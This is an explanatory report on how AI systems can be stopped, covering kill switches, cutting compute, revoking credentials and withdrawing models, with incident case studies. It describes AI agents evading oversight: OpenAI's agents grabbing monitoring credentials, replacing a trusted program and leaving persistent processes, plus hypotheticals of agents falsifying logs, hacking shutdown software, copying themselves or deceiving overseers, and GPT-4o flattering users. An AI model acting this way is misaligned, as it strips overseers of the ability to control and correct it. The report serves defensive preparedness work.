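A government's order to a developer can take effect abroad if the developer controls the computers there. An American company that receives a lawful order from the US government can switch off its servers in Ireland as easily as those in Texas, though customers or officials in Ireland may object.

Stopping an AI system is harder if someone else runs it. Second Thoughts points out that Microsoft ran its own copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, so two companies would have had to act to stop the model everywhere. If the second company is foreign, its own government may have to order it to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only where they are "consistent with applicable law", and a foreign company with no American business could ignore a fine.

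*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concludes that responding across borders requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Defenders had four weeks to arrange voluntary cooperation against Conficker C, but they might have only hours against an AI system that was copying itself to new data centres.

Governments could save some of that time by agreeing beforehand whom to call, what evidence they need and which temporary measures they will take on request. A foreign official who receives a shutdown request from an agency they have never dealt with could reasonably question whether it is genuine. During the Morris worm outbreak, the MIT team had similar trouble convincing Berkeley of its identity.

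### Practising the decision

A year before the Hugging Face break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied these problems for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising a loss of control, and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also differed in their approaches to escalation. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

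The study reports no timed exercise, and no AI company or government appears to have published one. The best measurements therefore come from the incidents of July 2026, in which no government ordered a stop.

A useful exercise would record when someone with authority first answers, when they decide and when engineers confirm that the system is off. It should start without warning, preferably at a weekend, as OpenAI's alerts did. It should also include some false alarms, because people will decide too easily if they know that every drill contains a real attack. Even then, the results would probably be optimistic, because people in a drill don't risk losing customers or their careers.

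### Letting someone, or something, act without asking

Pre-authorisation can give the decision to a person or to a program. Rocket launches have a range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. Second Thoughts suggests giving a similarly independent body, probably in government, the authority to shut down an AI system according to criteria set beforehand. Its officers would not lose money or status by stopping the system. But without constant access to the developer's monitoring and enough expertise to understand it, they would have to rely on the company they were supposed to overrule.

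A program can stop a system faster still. Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops to the trading halts that stock exchanges impose after a sharp fall, and to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Automatic stops are most valuable when a system acts faster than people can decide. At their average pace on 11 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would take more than 160 actions in the half hour that OpenAI now allows for ruling out a false alarm.

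One argument against automatic stops is that they could cause too many false alarms. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly stopped one in 10,000, the monitor would interrupt 100 legitimate tasks every day. Staff might respond by making it less sensitive or switching it off. An attacker who learned what triggers the stop could also set it off to disable a competitor's service or a hospital's.

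Stopping an AI system can cause harm. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction. If an automatic shutdown led to a serious injury, the company might therefore have to report it as an incident.

A capable agent might also interfere with an automatic stop. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The stop should therefore run on separate systems that the agents cannot reach, and someone should regularly check that it still works.

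Gruetzemacher recommends automatic stops for accidental losses of control, because these end once someone breaks the connections that sustain them. If an AI is deliberately resisting, Gruetzemacher prefers that people authorise a series of escalating measures, since the AI will adapt and the stronger measures, such as cutting off power, could do enormous damage. The distinction makes sense in theory but is hard to apply in the first half hour. As far as investigators could tell, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, yet they also found ways around the company's defences. Responders can pause one test without knowing which kind of incident they face, but they should establish this before shutting down a country's network.

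The formula for false alarms supports the same conclusion. Delaying most internal tests by a few hours does little harm, so developers have a strong case for pausing them automatically, even on weak evidence. For a product that hospitals or banks depend on, it is probably safer to give the decision to a named person who is always on call and can act without anyone's approval. Backup systems would make that person's decision easier because a mistaken shutdown would do less harm.

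## Cutting off an AI system's computing power

The most direct way to stop an AI system is to cut off its access to the chips it runs on. An operator can do this by ending one job or by shutting down a whole building. If responders know where the system is and control the machines, they can usually stop it within minutes. Finding every copy can take days, and some copies may be on machines that the developer can't reach.

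### From one job to a whole building

A job is a single running task, such as one test of a model, and a cluster is a group of linked machines that runs many jobs at once. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that the organisation able to operate a kill switch may not have developed the model. They suggest looking for the least disruptive switch that will end the incident.

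AI companies have published few timings, so most of the times below are rough estimates for a system that isn't resisting.

| Switch | Who holds it | Time once ordered | What else stops | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one job | Developer's on-call staff | Under a minute | Nothing, if the job is separate | Its chips are idle and it left nothing running |
| Stop every job of a model | Developer, plus anyone else running it | Minutes for known jobs; ten days at OpenAI to find the last known copy | Products and research that use the model | Search all machines for the weights |
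| Isolate a cluster | Whoever runs its network | Minutes | Other jobs that need a connection | Try to connect from inside and outside |
| Suspend a cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes, plus any legal checks | Everything the customer runs there | Provider's own usage records |
| Cut power to a building | Data centre operator | Minutes on site; hours or days if only the grid supply is cut | Everything in the building | Power meters and an inspection |

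Ending a job is quick because clusters do it routinely. Kubernetes, which manages jobs on many clusters, gives a job 30 seconds by default to shut down before killing it. Axios describes a more precise commercial tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account. MuleSoft says a halt order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of this.

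An agent may also have started other programs that keep running after its own job ends. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six groups of programs that the company's models had launched on its cluster. Earlier that month, an agent had replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's internal software store with its own version. Restarting certain jobs could have launched that version automatically, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Responders therefore need to check what a job has left behind before they restart anything.

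Isolating a cluster leaves the model running but unable to communicate outside the cluster. This is a good first step if the model might copy itself elsewhere. If its weights take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer a full copy in about 13 minutes. If the operator had capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days. A cap set in advance could therefore give people time to decide what to do.

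Isolating a single machine can backfire. When the cluster software Kubernetes loses contact with a machine, it typically waits about five minutes and then starts replacement jobs on other machines, while the originals may still be running on the isolated one. Before they disconnect anything, staff should therefore configure the cluster not to restart the job.

The same problem arises with whole buildings. On 20 October 2026, a power failure took down one of the zones in Google's London cloud region. Work moved to other zones, and the incident lasted just over six hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers pay for this protection, but it could also restart an AI system that had breached its limits in another building.

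Cutting off a data centre's grid supply may not shut it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note two recent cases in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and conclude that US officials could not lawfully order one quickly. The operator's staff can also switch off the backup supply, so a power cut works best with their cooperation.

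### Google's red button

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 provides the best measurement of how a prepared off switch performs. A policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and repeatedly crashed the system that checks customers' requests. Google then used its "red button" to turn off the faulty code in that system.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report in full. GitLab, a Google customer that hosts software projects, recorded the timing of its own disruption in its *Incident Review*.

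| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Google's engineers start assessing the problem |
| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause |
| 21 minutes | GitLab's alarms go off |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public incident report |
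| About 2 hours 10 minutes | GitLab's services start to recover |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | Google's us-central1 region recovers |
| About 3 hours | GitLab recovers fully |

Google had built the switch in advance, but it still took about half an hour after diagnosing the problem to finish rolling it out. BTW Media's *One policy every region* explains that engineers had to distribute the switch through the system that was failing. Google's status page also depended on the failed cloud, so the first public report took an hour. Some customers ran their monitoring tools on the same cloud, so they lost their warning system along with the service.

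An AI developer with a similar switch and full control of its machines could plausibly stop a known model everywhere in about half an hour. But the Google case is little guide to how long it would take to notice the problem, because crashing servers set off alarms at once, unlike OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Google's faulty code also did not resist removal.

Recovery in us-central1 took a long time because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and engineers had to slow them down. It is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to stop an AI system. A developer that had stopped all its AI services could face the same problem when it turned them back on, and fear of a slow restart may make people less willing to stop them.

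Regular tests would help with both. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. That would be a realistic test but might interrupt hospitals and emergency services. Testing one region at a time would probably find most of the faults with much less disruption.

### Why some copies keep running

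Large AI companies often rent computers from several cloud providers, and a stop is complete only when the slowest provider has acted. If each of five providers had a 90% chance of acting within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Within one provider, staff find jobs by their labels, which may be wrong or missing. Developers make many versions of a model and give some of them unrelated names. OpenAI had to stop both the model that attacked Hugging Face and the models derived from it. Staff could catch some mislabelled jobs by looking for busy chips that no known job accounts for, but this is harder if the AI system has falsified the records.

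On a shared cluster, an AI system that breaches its limits may be running on the same machines as other customers' work. The provider then has to separate the jobs, which takes time, or stop them all, which would interrupt other customers and so may make it hesitate.

The hardest copies to stop are on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals. The developer can't switch it off because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's machines. The firm could switch it off, but doesn't know anything is wrong because the agent sends it false logs.

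Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many sites, some of them abroad, could run a dangerous model that they could never have trained. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. A British switch would do little about a system running in the US.

### Whether an AI system can simply be switched off

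One argument that cutting off computing power would stop an AI system is that no program can run without chips and electricity. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a system far more intelligent than people would be bound by the limits of computation and physics. The most capable models also need specialised chips. A model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them, so an ordinary laptop could not run it at a useful speed.

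Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off switch is "technically trivial", adding, "You literally unplug a cable." Some of the people most worried about AI agree. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe shutting down a system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward.

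Cutting off computing power might not stop a dangerous AI system. Second Thoughts points out that the system might already have hacked the shutdown software or copied itself to another server. It could also spread many copies across a botnet, as Conficker did, and Barnett and colleagues think tracking down the copies could be "effectively impossible". The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that an AI system might become powerful very quickly, or without anyone noticing, in which case faster shutdown mechanisms would be only "a minor palliative". Colgan and colleagues suggest that a capable system might also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

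These arguments are compatible because they describe different situations. Both sides agree that people can stop a model in a known data centre but would struggle to stop one that has spread worldwide. They disagree about whether people would notice and act before a model spread, and how well it could run on whatever hardware it reached.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents are not known to have copied their own weights to outside machines, and OpenAI could shut them down. This supports the optimists' view of what has happened so far, but it is weaker evidence about future systems, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to leave. A system trying to survive would have had eleven and a half days to look for a way to escape.

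### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip could be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed this kind of "operating license" for AI chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a stricter version to Hall, in which each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute.

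The great advantage is that the authorities can shut down a chip without finding it, by no longer renewing its licence. But to stop only the dangerous system, they would need to know which chips it was using. Otherwise they would have to let every licence expire, including those for chips used by hospitals and banks.

The length of a licence affects how quickly chips stop after renewals end. If chips renew their licences at different times, a chip will run for an average of half a licence period after renewals end, which is 30 seconds for a one-minute licence and three and a half days for a one-week licence. A three-hour failure of the licensing service would stop every chip with a one-minute licence, but not chips that renewed one-week licences every day. Short licences would therefore make the licensing service as dangerous a single point of failure as CrowdStrike's update system was in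 2024.

The technology is not ready. Axios reports that versions of it exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of chip-based controls as "low", which they define as lacking even working prototypes. They also rated hardware-based tracking of a chip's location as "low", but rated controls at the level of a whole data centre as "high".

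Even if every new chip required a licence, existing chips would remain unlicensed. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, unlicensed chips would fall to a tenth of the total after two years, but they would still provide as much AI compute as the whole world had when the rule began. Models that run only on particular hardware would help, because a thief could not use the weights on an unlicensed chip. Barnett and colleagues rate that technology as "low" too.

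### Last-resort measures

If an AI system had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the US might be able to take alone and at short notice, and found severe problems with each.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics, but a metal-clad building without windows would weaken it tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland US with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for a first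 strike and retaliate. The pulse might also do more damage to the people fighting the AI system than to the system itself.

Another measure is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks someone could attempt in several ways:

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the US | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly |
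| The routing system, through which networks tell each other how to reach an address | Most of the internet would become unreachable if the largest network companies withdrew their routes | Most of these companies are probably outside the US, and an AI system might set up other routes |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and about 600 cables, besides private links and satellites |

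None of these measures would remove the AI system from machines it had already reached. Responders would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work. Administrators faced a similar problem in 1988 when they turned off their email.

The remaining option is to fight the system with other AI programs. Some could spread across computers and use up the processing power it needs, while others could hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the other two but highly speculative. A hunting program might be too weak to win if it were restrained enough to stay under human control, but without those restraints it might become a second emergency. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the system it was fighting would have to steal computing power.

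Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but expects them to be better wherever responders can identify the target. A list of data centres, with a tested phone number at each for someone who can shut it down, would be far cheaper than any of the global measures and probably more useful.

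## Revoking the credentials and network access an AI system holds

Responders who can't reach the machines an AI agent runs on may still be able to limit the harm by taking away its access to other systems. Disabling one known key takes seconds or minutes, but revoking everything an agent holds can take days, because staff have to find out what it has collected and repair the legitimate programs that rely on the same keys.

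### What an agent's access consists of

An agent may hold passwords and keys, which work until someone changes them, and tokens, which are passes that expire by themselves, often after an hour. Many agents act through a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Several programs may share one service account. A credential's issuer is whoever hands it out and can cancel it. The agent also needs a network route to each system it uses.

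An agent with the key to a service account might use it to gain other forms of access, such as by requesting tokens, creating accounts or scheduling jobs on another company's servers. Revoking the original credential may then come too late, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their example, an agent places a job in a queue. Staff then cancel the agent's task and revoke its token, and its program exits, but the job still runs because the queue had already accepted it.

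A small simulation also tested ways to stop an action that an agent had already scheduled. Cancelling the task alone did not stop the action, nor did only withdrawing the agent's authority at the source. The action failed once the service receiving it also refused work under the old authority.

### The order of work

Revoking an agent's access takes six steps:

1. List every credential and network route the operator gave the agent.
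2. Search its logs and the systems it reached for anything it acquired, such as secrets it read or accounts it created.
3. Disable all of these at their issuers and block the agent's connections.
4. Wait for any remaining tokens and stored approvals to expire.
5. Give new secrets to the legitimate programs that shared the old ones.
6. Check that every service refuses the old credentials.

Staff can block the agent's connections before they finish searching for its credentials, and usually should, because the block also keeps the agent from using credentials that nobody has found yet. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so staff may have to end the open ones separately. A block doesn't stop jobs waiting to run elsewhere, or prevent someone else from using keys the agent has already sent them.

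Finding all the credentials an AI agent holds is slow because agents can collect far more than their operators gave them, and a simple search of the logs can miss most of these credentials, as Hugging Face's did in July 2026.

Revoking credentials can fail if even a few are missed. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful token from the developers of Trivy, a free security scanner. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, as it acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March the attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' secrets. Staff contained this in about three hours, but the attackers returned three days later.

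According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), Trivy's developers took a few days to replace their credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once. The attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. Disabling every old credential before issuing new ones prevents this, but legitimate programs stop working until they receive the new ones.

The final check is necessary because a system can confirm a revocation without enforcing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways, which check whether an agent may use a tool. Two servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. When the researchers cut one server's link to its gateways, that server still confirmed and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 requests they received, out of 225 in total.

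Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own next steps. After its credential had supposedly been revoked, the agent made 344 more requests, 145 of which changed files or databases. When every gateway enforced the revocation, all 31 of its further requests failed. The researchers deliberately made the revocation fail in the first case, so these figures don't measure how often that happens in practice, but they do show that a refused request is much better evidence that access has ended than a confirmation is. If the agent has stopped making requests, staff can test the old credential at each service.

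### Seconds for one key, days for all of them

A key may keep working for a while even after it is correctly disabled. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten API keys, which programs use to reach Google's services, and then sent several requests a second with each key until it stopped working. The keys worked for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, because the deletion reached Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google first declined to change this but reopened the case on 22 May 2026, so the delay may now be shorter.

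Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Microsoft's tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Some Microsoft services now receive a signal when an administrator revokes a user's access, so they can refuse that user's token before it expires, as Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains.

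| What staff change | How long access may continue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud key | About 4 seconds | Leon, citing another researcher |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Newer key for Google's Gemini models | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Microsoft token, with revocation signals | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft |
| Older Google key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |
| Microsoft token, without signals | Up to 60 to 90 minutes | Office 365 for IT Pros |
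| Microsoft access policy or group membership | Up to a day | Microsoft |

Suppose an agent uses 12 services and holds a one-hour token for each, obtained at random times. Staff stop the issuers from renewing them. The average token lasts another 30 minutes, but the agent keeps some access until the last one expires. For *n* tokens with a lifetime of *T*, the average wait is:

*T* · *n* / (*n* + 1)

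With 60-minute tokens, the agent's last token would expire after about 55 minutes (60 × 12/13). At one action every eleven seconds, the pace of the Hugging Face attack on its busiest day, the agent could take about 300 actions in that time. With five-minute tokens, it could take about 25.

Suppose the agent has also read three passwords, each used by 20 other programs. Staff can disable the passwords in seconds, but that would stop 60 programs. If each program takes half an hour to update and test, two people will need 15 hours. Staff must choose between an outage of up to 15 hours and leaving the agent with working passwords for that long. With hundreds of secrets, as in July, the same work could take days.

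### How long leaked keys keep working

Owners often leave a key active even after someone tells them it has leaked. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched September 2025 records of about 10 million websites for keys that companies had published by mistake. They used harmless requests to test keys for 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, which had been public for an average of 12 months.

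The researchers then emailed the organisations responsible and checked the keys every day for two weeks. By the end, half the keys had disappeared from the websites, but owners had revoked only 26%. Deleting a key from a web page does not disable it, so anyone who has copied it can still use it.

The number of working keys fell from 1,175 to 865 in those two weeks, and to 660 by day 172. This implies a half-life of about a month at first and more than a year afterwards. Log4Shell patching slowed in a similar way.

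An AI developer in an emergency should do better than these website owners, who were dealing with an unexpected email from strangers and some of whom thought their keys were harmless. But the most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, possibly because they used the same key in more places, a problem that a large AI company would also have.

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports even slower revocation. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% a year later. GitGuardian attributes this to owners' fear of causing outages.

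### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

Revocation can be slow even when the issuer knows exactly what to revoke. DigiCert sells certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine website. In July 2024 the company found that some of its checks of who controlled a domain name had lacked a required underscore, and it estimated that this affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks (DigiCert, 2024). Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates, and customers had to install replacements before the revocation or risk losing their secure connections.

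The error affected 83,267 website certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. The times below come from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's report on a public forum where browser makers track such failures.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the error | – |
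| 29 July, 22:36 | It gives customers 24 hours' notice | 0 |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it | 13 hours |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court temporarily forbids the revocation | 20 hours |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow delays until 3 August | 21 hours |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It revokes the last of the website certificates | 4 days 21 hours |

DigiCert had spent 20 hours identifying the certificates and preparing the email notices, partly because the only team with access to the data wasn't available at first. Some customers then mistook the notices for a scam, and most had no automatic way to replace a certificate.

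DigiCert intended to grant delays only in exceptional circumstances, such as for critical infrastructure. So many customers applied that on 1 August it stopped sorting the requests and gave everyone who still needed time until 3 August. Google's Chrome team had said it could not grant exceptions to the industry's rules, and left DigiCert to weigh the risks. DigiCert warned that its public revocation records might take up to four more hours to show the revocations.

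One commenter on the forum argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have met the deadline but interrupted critical services, and DigiCert considered the chance of the error causing a security problem negligible. The delay was therefore probably reasonable, but a similar one would be much harder to justify if an AI agent were using the credentials to attack someone.

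DigiCert's contracts allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but that did not prevent the court order. An AI developer's customers might also take legal action or ask for more time, so the developer should decide beforehand who qualifies for a delay.

### Asking another organisation to act

If an agent has stolen credentials from another organisation, the developer usually can't revoke them. It has to find someone who can and convince them that the request is genuine, which is often difficult. Demir and colleagues tried several addresses for each website, but 58% of the 9,746 emails they sent bounced.

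GitHub, which hosts software projects, has removed this obstacle for many of its own tokens. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a service through which anyone can submit a token they have found, even someone else's. GitHub (2026) says it automatically revokes any valid token submitted this way. A developer that found stolen GitHub tokens in its agents' logs could therefore disable them without contacting the owners, though this might interrupt the owners' work.

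When GitHub finds another company's key, it can only warn that company. It scanned newly published code within seconds and notified the issuer of any key it recognised (Hutchings, 2019). The issuer then decides whether to revoke the key, replace it or just contact the owner, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. The total delay therefore depends on how quickly the issuer acts, and there seem to be no published figures for how long this typically takes.

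Such warnings don't cover every leak. For *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, ramimac published an Amazon key on GitLab instead of GitHub, and neither Amazon nor GitLab had reacted a week later. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a key to private models at the AI company xAI remained usable for about two months after an employee leaked it, even though the leak was on GitHub.

### Designs that shorten the task

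Giving each agent its own identity lets staff disable one agent without stopping the others and makes it easier to trace what that agent did. But it also creates more accounts to manage, which is considerable work for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

Another option is to keep the credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out permitted requests for the agent. Staff can then cut off the agent at the intermediary, and the agent has no reusable credentials to copy. But every request takes an extra step, and an attacker who broke into the intermediary could get all the credentials at once.

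Short-lived tokens reduce the wait for access to end when other forms of revocation fail. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes but notes that renewals slow agents down. If 1,000 agents each used 12 services, five-minute tokens would require 40 renewals a second, compared with about three for one-hour tokens. An outage at the issuer would also quickly stop all the agents, as with short chip licences.

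Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now combines revocation signals with tokens that last up to 28 hours, so a lost signal could leave an agent with access for more than a day. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that the signals now also cover some service accounts, which matter more for agents than human users' accounts do. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, instead relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves full revocation to a later version.

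Agents that delegate some of their authority to other agents are harder to cut off. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved" and recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If a token allowed only 20 operations, an agent could take at most 20 actions with it, even if revocation came late. Legitimate agents would have to renew their tokens more often, and the limit would not help much if a single operation could copy or delete a whole database.

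## Withdrawing a deployed model from its users

Withdrawing a model stops people and the products they have built from using it, whereas revoking its credentials only keeps it out of other people's computers. A developer can roll back to an earlier version, close the model to new requests, or have other companies remove it from their products. In the best-documented recent cases, a rollback took about a day, a closure less than five hours, and a removal more than seven months.

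| Act | Main steps | Who must act | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Choose an earlier version without the fault, load it and move users' requests to it | The developer, and any cloud provider that runs the model | Products tuned to the newer version |
| Closing to new requests | Refuse requests and tell customers | The developer, and every company that resells access | Products with no other model to switch to |
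| Removal from products | Find every use, choose and test a replacement, retrain staff | Each organisation that built on the model | Work that relies on the product, until the replacement is ready |

Closing a model to new requests also stops most agents that customers run on it, because an agent usually sends the model a new request at every step. Programs the agent has already started may keep running.

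### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong. OpenAI does not say when the first complaints arrived.

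Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This removed much of the problem within hours. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. CrowdStrike had withdrawn its faulty update in 78 minutes, but its customers then had to repair their machines, which ChatGPT's users did not have to do.

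OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules. The trial did not catch the fault because those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A staged release therefore does little to catch a fault that early users enjoy or cannot see.

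A rollback works only if the earlier version is free of the problem. OpenAI had good reason to trust the previous GPT-4o, since the flattery had become noticeably worse with the update. An earlier version of an AI system that breached its limits would be harder to trust, because it might have had the same tendency without anyone noticing. In July 2026, for instance, a model that OpenAI had already released took part in the attack on Hugging Face alongside the unreleased one.

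### Closing Fable 5 in one evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to US officials on 11 June. The next day the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval.

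| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials reportedly first demand that Anthropic pull the models | – |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the formal order | 0 |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business tells customers it is revoking access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
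| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Under 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, which hosts websites, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |

The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were offline by 10 p.m. The 1 p.m. demand is less certain, because Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* traces it to a single unnamed source. The times of the two evening notices come from copies on the monitoring site IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and are based on the assumption that the site uses UTC.

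The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It did know which organisations had Mythos 5, so it could restore that model to a set of approved American organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. A developer can therefore restrict a model to some of its users only if it can already identify them.

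Anthropic also needed other companies to act. It asked Amazon to revoke access in every region, and GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 that day throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. Companies further down the chain may find out late. Netlify's notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), came more than six hours after the model went offline. A product that relies on the model stops working unless its developer has written it to switch to another one.

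The conditions for this withdrawal were unusually favourable. Everyone knew which model to stop, Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5. The government was worried about people misusing the model, so responders also did not have to deal with an AI system that was evading them.

### Why the Pentagon needed seven months

A model is much harder to remove once an organisation relies on it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had insisted on limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

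Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology "immediately" gave some agencies six months to phase it out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* describes the transition period as an exception for the Pentagon, while Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that it covered civilian agencies too. Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition. The government evidently did not want to lose Claude at once, even though it was about to label the company a national security risk.

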